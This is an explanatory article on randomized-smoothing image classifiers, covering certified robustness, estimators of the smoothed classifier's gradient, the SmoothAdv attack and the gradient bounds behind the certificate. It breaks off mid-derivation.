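# Perceptually aligned gradients of randomized-smoothing classifiers

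## Smoothed classifiers and image-like gradients: the basic ideas

The input gradient of an image classifier is the direction in which one of its outputs rises fastest as the pixels change. For most neural networks this gradient looks like static. It is perceptually aligned when a person can recognise features of a class in it, or in the picture produced by following it step by step. In 2018 and 2019, a group at MIT described such gradients in networks that had gone through adversarial training, a method for making classifiers resist deliberate manipulation. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, then reported them in classifiers that use randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image.

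### Classifiers, gradients and attacks

An image classifier takes an image, which is a list x of d pixel values, and returns a score for each of k classes. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), d is 150,528. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, the logit z_i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

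p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))

The input gradient is the derivative of a logit, a probability or a loss with respect to each pixel of the input image. It has one entry per pixel value, so it has the shape of an image and can be displayed as one. Training a network uses derivatives with respect to its weights, but here the weights are fixed and the image varies.

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The usual measure of the alteration is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixels scaled to [0,1], an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel value across its whole range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Ordinary networks can fail under much smaller changes. In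 an example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary network's top class for a small photograph had a score 10.2 higher than the runner-up's, and an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead.

Attackers find such images with the input gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and, if the image has left a ball of fixed radius around the starting image, moves it back to the ball. An untargeted attack raises the classifier's loss on the true class, while a targeted attack raises the score of another class the attacker has picked.

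Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(x + δ, y; θ)

where L is the loss, y the true class and r the largest alteration allowed. In practice PGD finds a bad δ for each training image, the weights change to reduce the loss on the altered image, and the cycle starts again. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the resulting network comes without a guarantee: an attack that fails does not rule out a better one.

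### Smoothing and the certified radius

Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee. It starts from an ordinary neural network f, the base network, and builds a new classifier out of it:

f̂_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

A smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every pixel value and averages the base network's outputs over all possible noise draws. For a neural network, this average cannot be computed exactly, so it is estimated by averaging the outputs over a finite number of draws.

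Smoothing can be soft or hard. In soft smoothing, f ends in a softmax, and the smoothed classifier averages the probabilities over noisy copies of the input. In hard smoothing, each noisy copy counts as one vote for its top class, and a class's score is its share of the votes. If the base network gives "terrier" a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, and this is the top class, the soft score is 0.6 and the hard score is 1. Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantee for hard smoothing. Kaur and colleagues use soft smoothing, which is better suited to studying gradients because a single vote jumps from one class to another and has zero gradient between jumps.

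The guarantee is a distance. Let p_A be the smoothed score of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. The prediction then stays the same for every change to the image whose ℓ2 norm is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius grows to about 1.16.

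The formula holds for both versions and assumes nothing about the base network. Its proof uses a limit on how fast a smoothed score can change. Cohen and colleagues also show that the formula is tight: no larger ball can be guaranteed safe from p_A and p_B alone, because some base network with exactly those scores would change its answer just outside the ball. Real networks are usually stable somewhat beyond the certified radius. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a form of PGD, they found a successful alteration within 1.5 times that radius for 17% of the images they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, and Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier can also get one for an image it confidently misclassifies.

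Because p_A is an estimate, the certificate holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on p_A, then set p_B to one minus that bound. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies without a certificate.

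### Why the base network trains on noise

The formula is of little use when p_A is low, as it usually is for a vanilla network, meaning one trained on clean images with no robustness method. In d dimensions, a Gaussian noise vector has a length of about σ√d. For an ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.5, that is about 194, roughly three hundred times the radius of 0.64 in the example above. p_A is low because the noisy copies lie so far from the clean photographs that they are unlike anything in a vanilla network's training data. To address this, Cohen and colleagues train the base network on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ, following Lécuyer and colleagues' earlier work on smoothing.

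*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares smoothed classifiers with and without noise training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With noise training, 55.7% of images were both labeled correctly and certified at a radius of 0.5, compared with 10.6% without it, which is about what guessing would give. These figures are for Laplace noise and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute pixel changes), but the problem for the base network is the same.

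The noise level sets a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. At fixed p_A and p_B the certified radius is proportional to σ, but more noise hides more of the picture, and the scores fall. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show both effects:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0; 19% at radius 2.0 |
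| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Objects in larger images can remain visible under more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224-pixel image yields a 56-pixel image with a quarter of the noise, so noise that hides an object in a 56-pixel image may leave it visible in a 224-pixel one.

Smoothing is still one of the main certified defences, though Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, note a persistent gap between the robustness it certifies and the robustness observed under attack. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing shares the state of the art for ℓ2 changes with Lipschitz networks, whose architecture limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Those networks give a deterministic certificate from a single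 pass, but they have done worse on ImageNet. The best model in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has two billion parameters and reaches 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, whereas Cohen and colleagues reached 37% in 2019 with a much smaller base network. The main drawback of smoothing is still the computation needed to classify many noisy copies of each input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* cuts certification time nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with an analytic approximation.

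### The first reports of image-like gradients

Image-like gradients came from adversarial training rather than from this work on certificates, which did not aim to produce them. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks, one normally and one adversarially, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a part of ImageNet regrouped into broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They then displayed the gradient of the loss at individual test images, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The gradients were noise for the normally trained networks but followed edges and other visible features of the object for the adversarially trained ones.

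In their second experiment, they started from a test image and ran PGD to raise the loss, in a ball much larger than the one used in training. The vanilla networks produced noisy versions of the original, while the adversarially trained networks produced images that often passed for members of another class. Blending these images with the originals gave a plausible, gradual change from one class to the other.

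Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate images. They sampled a blurry seed from a Gaussian fitted to the images of a class, then ran targeted PGD to raise that class's score. With small changes, the same procedure filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution images and turned horses into zebras. It generated images even with their ImageNet classifier, which was only 45% accurate.

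Santurkar and colleagues' images scored 259 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate classifier labels with confidence, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers as well, including the one that computes the Inception Score. The Fréchet Inception Distance is therefore probably the fairer measure. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that the internal features of adversarially robust networks can also be visualised and manipulated directly.

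### Two meanings of "perceptually aligned"

The two experiments of Tsipras and colleagues correspond to two meanings of "perceptually aligned gradients" that the literature has not always distinguished. The first is that a single gradient at a single image highlights the features that matter to the class. The second is that many successive gradient steps produce an image of the class. Neither property obviously implies the other. A single gradient may trace the outline of the dog in a photograph without indicating how to draw a cat, and several hundred noisy gradients may add up to a coherent picture if the noise differs from step to step and cancels out.

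Santurkar and colleagues use the second meaning, as do Kaur and colleagues, whom Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit with coining the term. Srinivas and colleagues assign the first meaning to Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, but that paper draws on both meanings. It defines the property through the gradient itself, but tests for it by running a large targeted attack and looking at the resulting image. Srinivas and colleagues themselves use the term for both, and also for a third observation, that averaging a network's gradients over noisy copies of an image (a technique called SmoothGrad) tends to give a sharper picture than the plain gradient does. In most of this work, people judge the images by eye. Ganz and colleagues wrote that no quantitative measure existed.

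### Adversarial training or robustness?

In the MIT group's reports, every network that produced recognisable images was robust and had been adversarially trained, so the results could not show whether the robustness or the training was responsible. Tsipras and colleagues, who called their experiments exploratory, gave reasons that support different answers. One was a conjecture about the training problem. Adversarial training sets a minimisation against a maximisation, as do generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. If this structure causes the effect, a classifier made robust in some other way should not show it.

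Their other reason was that people's judgement of a picture is invariant to tiny changes in its pixels. A classifier with the same invariance has to base its answers on changes large enough to see, so its gradient should point towards such changes. If this is right, it does not matter how the classifier was made robust. There was already some evidence for this. Tsipras and colleagues cite earlier work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised large input gradients during training and obtained more human-aligned gradients, along with targeted adversarial examples that resembled the target class. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez had worked only with digits and written characters.

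Smoothed classifiers allow a test on real photographs. They are provably robust within the certified radius, and their base network can learn from randomly noisy images alone, without adversarial examples.

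## How the gradient of a smoothed classifier is estimated

The gradient of a smoothed classifier, like its output, can only be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. The estimate can use either of two exact formulas. The first averages the base network's gradients and needs backpropagation, the procedure that computes a network's derivatives from the output back to the input. The second needs only the network's outputs, each multiplied by the noise added to that copy. With a few dozen copies of an ImageNet photograph, the first formula gives a usable gradient, while the second gives almost pure noise.

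### Two exact formulas

Let f be a single output of the base network, such as the probability of a target class, and let f̂ be its smoothed version. The first formula moves the derivative inside the average:

∇f̂(x) = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = E[∇f(x + ε)]

Shifting x shifts every noisy copy of x by the same amount, so the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use this identity to show that SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed network.

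The second formula comes from writing the average as an integral. Let μ be the density of the noise, and substitute u = x + ε:

f̂(x) = ∫ f(x + ε) μ(ε) dε = ∫ f(u) μ(u − x) du

Now x appears only in the density, and f does not have to be differentiable. The Gaussian density μ(u − x) is proportional to exp(−‖u − x‖²/(2σ²)), so its gradient with respect to x is μ(u − x) times (u − x)/σ². Differentiating under the integral and changing the variable back gives

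∇f̂(x) = ∫ f(u) ((u − x)/σ²) μ(u − x) du = E[(ε/σ²) f(x + ε)]

The formula adds up the noise vectors, each weighted by the network's output on the image with that noise added, so directions that raise the output count for more than their opposites. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (Petersen, Borgelt et al., 2024) gives the same derivation for other kinds of noise. In the general formula, the output is multiplied by the gradient of the noise's negative log-density, which is ε/σ² for Gaussian noise.

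Integration by parts connects the two formulas. In one dimension, let φ_σ be the density of N(0, σ²), whose derivative is −(t/σ²)φ_σ(t). For a function g without jumps,

∫ g′(t) φ_σ(t) dt = ∫ g(t) (t/σ²) φ_σ(t) dt

because the boundary term g(t)φ_σ(t) vanishes at both ends if g grows more slowly than the Gaussian decays. In terms of averages, E[g′(ε)] = E[ε g(ε)]/σ². This is Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein. For an image, one applies it to a single pixel value, holding the noise on all the others fixed, and then averages over the others. Doing this for every pixel value turns E[∇f(x + ε)] into E[(ε/σ²) f(x + ε)].

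The formulas hold under different conditions, and the one with the noise weights requires only that f not grow too fast. If f outputs a probability, it always meets this condition because its values lie between 0 and 1. This includes a hard classifier, which outputs only 0 or 1. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that Gaussian smoothing makes even a hard classifier infinitely differentiable.

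Averaging the gradients also requires that f have no jumps. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) require local Lipschitz continuity in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, which compares the two approaches for robot control. This means that within any small region, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Most image classifiers meet this condition. Their usual activation function, the ReLU, has a kink at zero but no jump, and Gaussian noise lands exactly on a kink with probability zero. *ENGINE* (2026), on training language models without backpropagation, uses a stricter condition, that the gradient itself be Lipschitz. The gradient then grows at most linearly and the function at most quadratically, which justifies both the integration by parts and the differentiation under the average. ReLU networks don't meet this stricter condition,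 since their gradient jumps at each kink, but it isn't necessary for averaging the gradients.

### Where the formulas part: a step function

A simple hard classifier takes a single input x and outputs 1 if x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Its smoothed version is the probability that x + ε is at least zero, which is Φ(x/σ), a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve's slope is φ(x/σ)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, the slope is about 0.80.

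Averaging the gradients misses this slope completely. The step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, and no noisy copy ever lands exactly on the jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and so is their average. The noise-weighted formula gets the right answer:

E[(ε/σ²) · 1{x + ε ≥ 0}] = (1/σ²) ∫ from −x to ∞ of t φ_σ(t) dt = φ_σ(x) = φ(x/σ)/σ

Suh and colleagues also use this example, and point out that the sampled gradients are all identical, so their measured variance is zero and does not reveal the error.

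A network that ends in a softmax has no jumps, but it can be steep enough to cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the step is replaced by a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, centred on zero. Averaging the gradients is now unbiased, and the correct answer at x = 0 is still about 0.80. But each noisy copy has a chance of only about 0.0008 of landing on the ramp, where the gradient is 1,000. With 20 copies, the estimate is exactly zero about 98% of the time and nearly always 50 otherwise. Suh and colleagues use the term "empirical bias" for this effect, in which an estimator that is right on average can look consistently wrong in any sample of practical size.

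Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) conclude from a similar example in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* that a reliable estimate needs a number of copies at least proportional to the largest gradient the base network can have. For an ordinary deep network, computing that maximum is NP-hard, and the known upper bounds tend to be very large. Averaged gradients therefore have no useful accuracy guarantee, which matters much less for making pictures than for a certificate.

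### The estimators step by step

Each exact formula becomes an estimator when a sample mean replaces the expectation. The averaged-gradient estimator works as follows:

1. Draw N noise vectors ε_1, …, ε_N from N(0, σ²I).
2. Run the base network on each noisy copy x + ε_i.
3. Backpropagate the chosen output to the pixels of each copy.
4. Average the N gradients.

Averaging ∇f(x + ε) over N noisy copies of x gives an estimate of ∇f̂(x), the gradient of the smoothed classifier. This takes N forward and N backward passes. The estimate is unbiased if f has no jumps. Its expected squared error is (E‖∇f(x + ε)‖² − ‖∇f̂(x)‖²)/N, so it depends on how much the gradient varies between copies.

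The Stein estimator replaces the backward passes with a multiplication:

1. Draw N noise vectors as before.
2. Run the base network on each noisy copy and record the output f(x + ε_i).
3. Subtract a constant c from each output and multiply the result by ε_i/σ².
4. Average the N products.

The constant c leaves the expected value unchanged because the noise has mean zero, but a good choice of c makes the estimate less noisy. The Stein estimator needs N forward passes and no backward pass, so the program does not have to store the network's intermediate activations. A single set of passes gives the gradients for all k classes, whereas the averaged-gradient estimator needs separate backward passes for each class. The Stein estimator is unbiased for both hard and soft classifiers. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, a 2024 textbook, calls the averaged-gradient estimator the path gradient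 estimator and describes the Stein estimator as the Gaussian case of the score function estimator, which is known as REINFORCE in reinforcement learning.

The Stein estimator can need far more samples than the averaged-gradient estimator because it uses only forward passes, which return one number each instead of one for every pixel value, as a backward pass does. If f(x) = a·x + b, every noisy copy has the same gradient a, so the averaged-gradient estimator is exact with one copy. A single Stein sample, even with c = f(x), is ε(a·ε)/σ², which has mean a but an expected squared error of (d + 1)‖a‖². For a 224 by 224 color photograph, the Stein estimator therefore needs about 150,000 forward passes to bring its expected squared error down to ‖a‖².

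### Three objectives

To paint a target class t into an image, one has to choose what to increase. Let p_t and z_t be the base network's probability and logit for that class. Three objectives appear in this literature:

- the class probability, E[p_t(x + ε)], which is the smoothed classifier's own output
- the cross-entropy loss, −log E[p_t(x + ε)], which one lowers
- the expected logit, E[z_t(x + ε)]

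The class probability and the expected logit are plain averages, so the averaged-gradient estimator is unbiased for both. The cross-entropy takes the logarithm of an average, and its gradient is usually estimated with the plug-in estimator. This estimator runs the N noisy copies forward, averages their probabilities for the target, takes the logarithm and backpropagates through the whole calculation, which requires N forward and N backward passes. Kaur and colleagues knew of no unbiased alternative.

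Writing p_i for p_t(x + ε_i), the plug-in gradient is

∇ log((1/N) Σ p_i) = Σ ∇p_i / Σ p_i = Σ w_i ∇log p_i, where w_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_N)

Each noisy copy's weight is proportional to the probability the classifier assigns to the target class on that copy. Suppose the target is "terrier" and the probabilities on three copies are 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. Their weights are then 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the copy whose noise happens to look most like a terrier largely determines the estimate. The estimator for the expected logit is (1/N) Σ ∇z_t(x + ε_i), which gives each of the three copies a weight of one third.

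The plug-in estimator is biased because it divides one sample average by another, and the mean of a ratio is not the ratio of the means. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/N. It is largest at N = 1, where the plug-in gradient is ∇log p_t(x + ε), whose average is the gradient of E[log p_t(x + ε)]. This is a different objective, with the logarithm inside the average, and increasing it means looking for an image that the base network assigns to the target under most noise draws. Cohen and colleagues had suggested attacking smoothed classifiers this way and found it ineffective.

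For the same noise vectors, the plug-in gradient is the averaged-gradient estimate for the class probability divided by the mean of the p_i, a positive number. The two estimates therefore point in the same direction, and an attack that rescales every gradient to a fixed length would take the same steps with either, despite the plug-in gradient's bias.

The gradient of the expected logit, by contrast, points in a different direction. The gradient of log p_t at a noisy copy is ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j, so following it raises the target's logit relative to the others, whereas the expected logit depends only on the target's logit. Adding the same amount to all logits leaves the softmax unchanged, so an image can gain in expected logit without gaining in probability. The expected logit's gradient is strictly that of a smoothed logit function, not of the smoothed classifier, whose guarantees do not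 cover it. Kaur and colleagues nevertheless used it for most of their images, which they thought looked better that way.

| Estimator | Estimates the gradient of | Forward passes | Backward passes | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged-gradient | class probability or expected logit | N | N | none if f has no jumps; returns zero for a hard classifier |
| Plug-in | cross-entropy | N | N | biased, about 1/N |
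| Stein | class probability (hard or soft) or expected logit | N | 0 | none |

### How many samples the Stein estimator needs

For a hard classifier, the noise of the Stein estimator has a simple closed form. Mohapatra and colleagues subtract 1/2 from the output, which turns 0 and 1 into −1/2 and +1/2. A single sample is then ±ε/(2σ²), with a squared length of ‖ε‖²/(4σ⁴). Since ‖ε‖² averages dσ², the expected squared length of one sample is

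dσ²/(4σ⁴) = d/(4σ²)

Nearly all of this is noise, because the true gradient is tiny by comparison. Its squared length can never exceed 1/(2πσ²), a limit that follows from the same facts as the certificate and that a classifier reaches only if its decision boundary is flat and passes through x. Averaging n samples divides the noise by n. It falls to the size of the largest possible gradient when

d/(4σ²n) = 1/(2πσ²), so n = πd/2

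The noise level cancels out of the required number of samples. A CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) needs about 4,800 samples, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph needs about 236,000.

Even when noise and signal are equal, the estimated gradient lies at about 45 degrees to the true one. Reaching this accuracy takes the fewest samples when the true gradient has its maximum length, and a gradient one tenth as long needs a hundred times as many. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, is at most about 0.16 with 128 samples on CIFAR-10 and at most about 0.01 with 20 samples on ImageNet.

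Mohapatra and colleagues wanted to use the gradient of the hard smoothed classifier to enlarge its certified region. They report that a useful high-confidence estimate of the full vector would take far more samples, 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. Their standard is much stricter than equal noise and signal. By the formula above, 10 billion samples would reduce the typical error on CIFAR-10 to about 0.07% of the largest possible gradient. In both calculations, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d.

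Mohapatra and colleagues instead estimate only the length of the gradient. They split the samples into two independent groups, compute a Stein estimate from each, and take the dot product. Because the errors in the two estimates are independent, they cancel on average and leave the squared length. In their experiments, they used 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. According to Levine and colleagues, who worked on the same certificate at the same time, this method needs a number of samples proportional to √d, compared with d for their own estimator of the length. The method doesn't help in drawing a picture of the gradient, because that requires its direction.

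### The SmoothAdv attack

The most direct comparison of the estimators comes from work on attacks. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) sought adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier itself. They attacked the soft version and found that the resulting images also fooled the hard one. Their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for the image within a given ℓ2 distance of the original that maximises −log E[p_y(x + ε)], where y is the true class. It uses PGD with the plug-in gradient and reuses the same noise vectors at every step, which they expected to stabilise the search.

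They tested SmoothAdv on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, using 20 PGD steps. No attack can push a smoothed classifier's accuracy below its certified accuracy, so a stronger attack brings the accuracy closer to that limit. With a single noisy copy, SmoothAdv did worse than ordinary PGD on the base network, as one might expect, because the estimate then follows the wrong objective. The attack grew stronger as the number of copies increased to 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128, but using more than 128 brought no noticeable improvement.

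The Stein estimator produced a weak attack at the numbers of copies Salman and colleagues tried. They suspected that its variance was too high. The calculation above supports this, since at 128 copies the estimate is close to a right angle from the true gradient. They also give the estimator without a subtracted constant, which makes the noise about four times as large as the d/(4σ²) above for an image whose true class has a probability near 1 on most copies. Their result is therefore evidence against using the Stein estimator with few samples and no subtracted constant, but it does not test the underlying formula.

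Salman and colleagues also used SmoothAdv in training. They attacked each training image, added Gaussian noise to the result and trained the base network on that. This raised the share of ImageNet images both correctly classified and certified from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5. Training used one to eight noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, far fewer than testing. On CIFAR-10, more copies during training tended to give higher certified accuracy.

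### Reducing the variance

The subtracted constant c is called a baseline, and using one improves the Stein estimator with the least added computation. For a hard classifier that predicts the class on a fraction p of the noisy copies, the noise per sample is close to (d/σ²) · E[(f − c)²], which is smallest at c = p. The table gives the factor in front of d/σ² for two values of p, assuming the classifier also predicts the class on the clean image, so f(x) = 1.

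| Method | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| c = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| c = f(x) = 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| c = p | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Paired noise, per forward pass | at most 0.10 | at most 0.40 |

The true p is unknown, so the leave-one-out baseline estimates it for each copy as the mean output of the remaining N − 1 copies. This needs no extra passes and introduces no bias, since the other copies are independent of that copy's noise vector. Using f(x) as the baseline instead takes one extra pass and works best when f is smooth. The difference f(x + ε) − f(x) is then small when σ is small, which stops the noise in the gradient estimate from growing without limit as σ shrinks.

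Paired noise, also called antithetic sampling, evaluates the network at x + ε and x − ε, multiplies ε by half the difference between the outputs, and divides by σ². Anything the two outputs share cancels, so for a hard classifier, a pair contributes only when its two votes differ. *Learning Physics-Informed Neural Networks without Stacked Back-propagation* (2022) combines pairing with the f(x) baseline to compute derivatives of Gaussian-smoothed networks. Neither pairing nor the baseline is always better, and *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) gives an example favoring each. Levine and colleagues also sample in pairs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they use the agreement between the votes to enlarge certificates, not to estimate a gradient.

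Petersen and colleagues compared up to 24 combinations of such methods on sorting, shortest paths and other problems whose solutions change in jumps. When they measured the variance directly, on sorting and shortest paths, the leave-one-out baseline consistently gave the lowest. Pairing helped plain random sampling, but not once they added that baseline. They also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the noise vectors more evenly than random sampling does. Its best form divides every dimension into at least two parts, which would require at least 2^3072 samples for a CIFAR-10 image. Latin hypercube sampling, a sparser version, avoids this requirement and still did well, though on problems much smaller than an image. They conclude that estimators without backpropagation are generally competitive only where ordinary gradients do not exist.

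None of these methods removes the dependence on d. In the linear example, the baseline was already perfect and the error was still (d + 1)‖a‖². *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag, 2026) addresses this dependence with an unbiased estimator that shifts the coordinates by exponentially distributed amounts. For Lipschitz functions, it lowers the general bound on the estimate's mean squared length from order d² to order d. An optimiser then needs fewer steps by a factor of d, but each step requires correspondingly more function evaluations, so the bound on their total number stays at order d². Forward passes take most of the compute for a smoothed classifier, and the method does not guarantee fewer of them in the worst case. Its Lipschitz assumption also rules out hard classifiers.

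Another approach, used by Suh and colleagues, is to take a weighted average of the averaged-gradient and Stein estimates. It relies on backpropagation where the function is smooth and moves towards the Stein estimate near jumps. They found that choosing the weights by measured variance alone can go badly wrong because, as the step function shows, the averaged-gradient estimate is wrong near a jump but has low variance. They therefore limit how inaccurate the mixture may be. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) revisits such estimators, also for control problems. In principle, they would suit a base network with a very steep softmax.

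### Which estimator made the pictures

Kaur and colleagues made their images by applying the averaged-gradient estimator to the expected logit, with 20 noisy copies per step. They tried between 1 and 75 copies and saw little difference between images made with 20 or more, but those made with a single copy looked somewhat less developed. They also made some images with the plug-in estimator to compare objectives. They did not use the Stein estimator, and the test by Salman and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, not what the altered images looked like.

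For a soft classifier, the choice of formula should not affect what the gradient looks like, given enough samples, because both formulas describe the same vector. A hard classifier requires the formula that uses only forward passes, because backpropagation cannot compute its gradient. A barely adequate estimate needs 236,000 forward passes, which would have taken over four minutes at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet in 2019. At that speed, an image that needs 300 gradient steps would have taken most of a day.

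## What smoothing guarantees about the size of the gradient

Gaussian smoothing bounds the length of a class score's gradient for any base network. The bound depends only on the noise level σ and the score itself, and the certified radius follows from it. Because the bound barely constrains the gradient's direction, it only partly supports one possible explanation for image-like gradients, that the gradient has to point towards something large enough to see since no small change can move the score much.

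### A first bound

Let f be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as the base network's probability for one class, and let f̂ be its smoothed version. Salman and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of f̂, the most it can change per unit of change in the image, is at most √(2/π)/σ. The proof takes only a few lines. By the Stein formula of the previous section, the slope of f̂ in the direction of a unit vector u is

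u·∇f̂(x) = E[(u·ε/σ²) f(x + ε)]

Since f lies between 0 and 1, the slope cannot exceed the value obtained by setting f to 1 and taking the absolute value of u·ε:

u·∇f̂(x) ≤ E|u·ε|/σ²

However many pixels the image has, u·ε is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Choosing u along the gradient turns the slope into the gradient's length:

‖∇f̂(x)‖ ≤ √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ

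Replacing f with f − 1/2 halves this bound. Subtracting a constant does not change the average in the Stein formula, and f − 1/2 is at most 1/2 in absolute value. The length of the gradient is therefore at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ.

### The sharper bound

The first bound ignores the score p = f̂(x). A score near 0 or 1 leaves much less room for a steep slope, because f must then take nearly the same value on almost all noisy copies. To use this, write s = u·ε/σ, which is a standard normal number, so that

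σ u·∇f̂(x) = E[s f(x + ε)], where E[f(x + ε)] = p

The function f gives each noise vector a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must average p. The average of s times the weight is then largest when the noise vectors with the largest s get weight 1 and the rest get weight 0. Let h be the function that assigns these weights, so h = 1 where s ≥ c and h = 0 elsewhere. Setting c = −Φ⁻¹(p) makes the probability that s ≥ c equal to p.

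To check that no f does better, consider the product (h − f)(s − c). Where s ≥ c, h is 1 and so at least as large as f, while where s < c, h is 0 and so at most f. The product is therefore never negative, and averaging it gives

E[s h] − E[s f] ≥ c(E[h] − E[f]) = 0

The best possible value is E[s h], the integral of tφ(t) from c to infinity, which equals φ(c). Because φ is symmetric, this is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and so

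‖∇f̂(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ

The right-hand side peaks at p = 0.5, where it equals the 0.40/σ found above, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the gradient of Φ⁻¹(f̂(x)) has length at most 1/σ, which means that Φ⁻¹(f̂) is 1/σ-Lipschitz. Salman and colleagues prove the same result by moving weight from one set of noise vectors to another and showing that the average can only rise.

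At σ = 0.5, the gradient's ℓ2 norm is at most 0.80 when p = 0.5, but only about 0.05 when p = 0.99. The same result limits how quickly an image can change class. Raising a score p from 1% to 99% raises Φ⁻¹(p) from −2.33 to 2.33, an increase of 4.65. At σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) can increase by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the change to the image must have an ℓ2 norm of at least 2.33. The first, unrefined bound guarantees only 0.61.

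| Noise level σ | Longest gradient at p = 0.5 | Longest gradient at p = 0.01 or 0.99 | Shortest change from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.11 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.33 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 4.65 |

### From the bound to the certificate

The certificate follows by applying the sharper bound to two classes at once. After a change δ to the image, the top class A still satisfies

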